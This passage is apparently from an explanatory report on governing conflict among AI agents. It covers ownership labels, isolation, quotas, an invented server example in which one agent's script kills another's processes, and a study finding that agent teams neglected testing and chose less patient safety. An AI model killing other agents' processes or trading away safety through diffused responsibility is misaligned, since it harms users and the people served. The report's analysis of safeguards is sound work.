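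Visible ownership means that anyone can tell which agent started a process or made a booking. This could prevent an agent from mistaking a rival's process for one it had left running itself. The companion report recommends a unique identifier for each agent, but notes that some systems create, copy and delete agents so quickly that they need temporary credentials.

Casper and Mindermann's companion report describes stability among multiple agents as one of the newest areas of governance and its own findings as exploratory. It cites a Chinese standards report that lists "conflict deadlock" and "resource overload" as separate threats. These roughly match interference and exploitation, although agents can also block each other without attacking. The case for these safeguards rests mostly on recommendations and existing practice, and there is little measurement of how much they reduce conflict.

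Isolation can also limit useful collaboration. In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Sonnet 5 agents shared more code and still merged most of their changes, so isolation isn't the only way to prevent conflicts.

Permissions can't settle a disagreement about which language a backend should use, so someone has to decide. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree in advance on who will settle disputes and allow a period for cancelling important deals. They also suggest recording agents' past conduct, which works only if an agent can't return under a new identity. Anthropic observes that agents currently have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

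If AI agents are prevented from attacking each other but their consumption isn't limited, they might try to use up a shared resource before their rivals do. In the model from *Competition drives excessive recruitment in collective search*, groups send foragers to a shared site where each forager gets less as use increases. A group can monopolise the site only by making foraging there less rewarding, so its best response to a rival is sometimes to send more foragers. According to the paper, this effect should disappear if groups can interfere with each other directly. Nobody has tested whether AI agents behave similarly, but the possibility is a reason to introduce quotas along with tighter permissions.

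### An invented example: one server with two faults

Suppose agents A and B each run a six-hour calculation on a server with 64 gigabytes of memory. Each calculation takes up 10 more gigabytes every hour until it reaches 40. The agents share an account, and A has written a script that runs every three hours and stops any unfamiliar process.

B's process disappears after three hours. The operator sees that memory was almost full and doubles it to 128 gigabytes. When B tries again, its process still disappears after three hours, because A's script doesn't depend on how much memory is free.

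The operator then removes the extra memory and gives each agent its own account, so A's script can't stop B's process. But after 3.2 hours the two calculations fill all 64 gigabytes, and the operating system shuts one of them down. The table compares these remedies with others.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| 128 gigabytes of memory | A's script stops B's process after 3 hours |
| Separate accounts | Memory runs out after 3.2 hours and one process ends |
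| Separate accounts and a limit of 32 gigabytes each | Both calculations fail after 3.2 hours |
| Separate accounts and 128 gigabytes of memory | Both finish after 6 hours |
| Separate accounts and a queue | One finishes after 6 hours and the other after 12 |

The equal limit fails because each agent gets less than it needs, which is also how a pure scramble can kill every animal. A queue gives one agent at a time the memory it needs, and it costs less than adding memory.

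The distinction helps here because it prompts the operator to look for the cause before buying anything. The operator can check the operating system's log to see whether the system ended the process because memory ran out. If it didn't, the operator can look for a command from another agent, which is much easier to trace when each agent has its own account. An experienced administrator would probably check both without knowing any ecology, and all the remedies are standard. But the distinction is a useful reminder that a shortage and an attack can occur together, and that fixing one may merely reveal the other.

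### Making one agent responsible

If every agent keeps strictly to its own work, nobody may deal with problems that affect them all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

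The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

Teams mostly chose less safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another.

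Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the finished system or to fix harm they noticed outside their own part of the work. The researchers tried several remedies, and the table shows how many percentage points each added to the team's safety score across all five models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of that gain came from agents testing the system, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

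| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team (points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either. A lead combined with a document worked best. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more. The explanation was weaker in the news task, where testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

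This is indirect evidence about competition, since the agents shared one goal and all ran on Claude models. But similar neglect could affect a shared server, where an agent that attends only to its own calculation has no reason to notice that memory is running out for everyone. The computing-budget teams in *Worse Together* likewise did better when one agent directed the others.

However, the remedy conflicts with narrow permissions, because the safety lead could change any file, whoever was working on it. This is reasonable in a team with one goal. If the agents work for different users, a lead that also serves one of those users would be a competitor with power over everyone else's work, so a neutral scheduler or a person would have to take the role.
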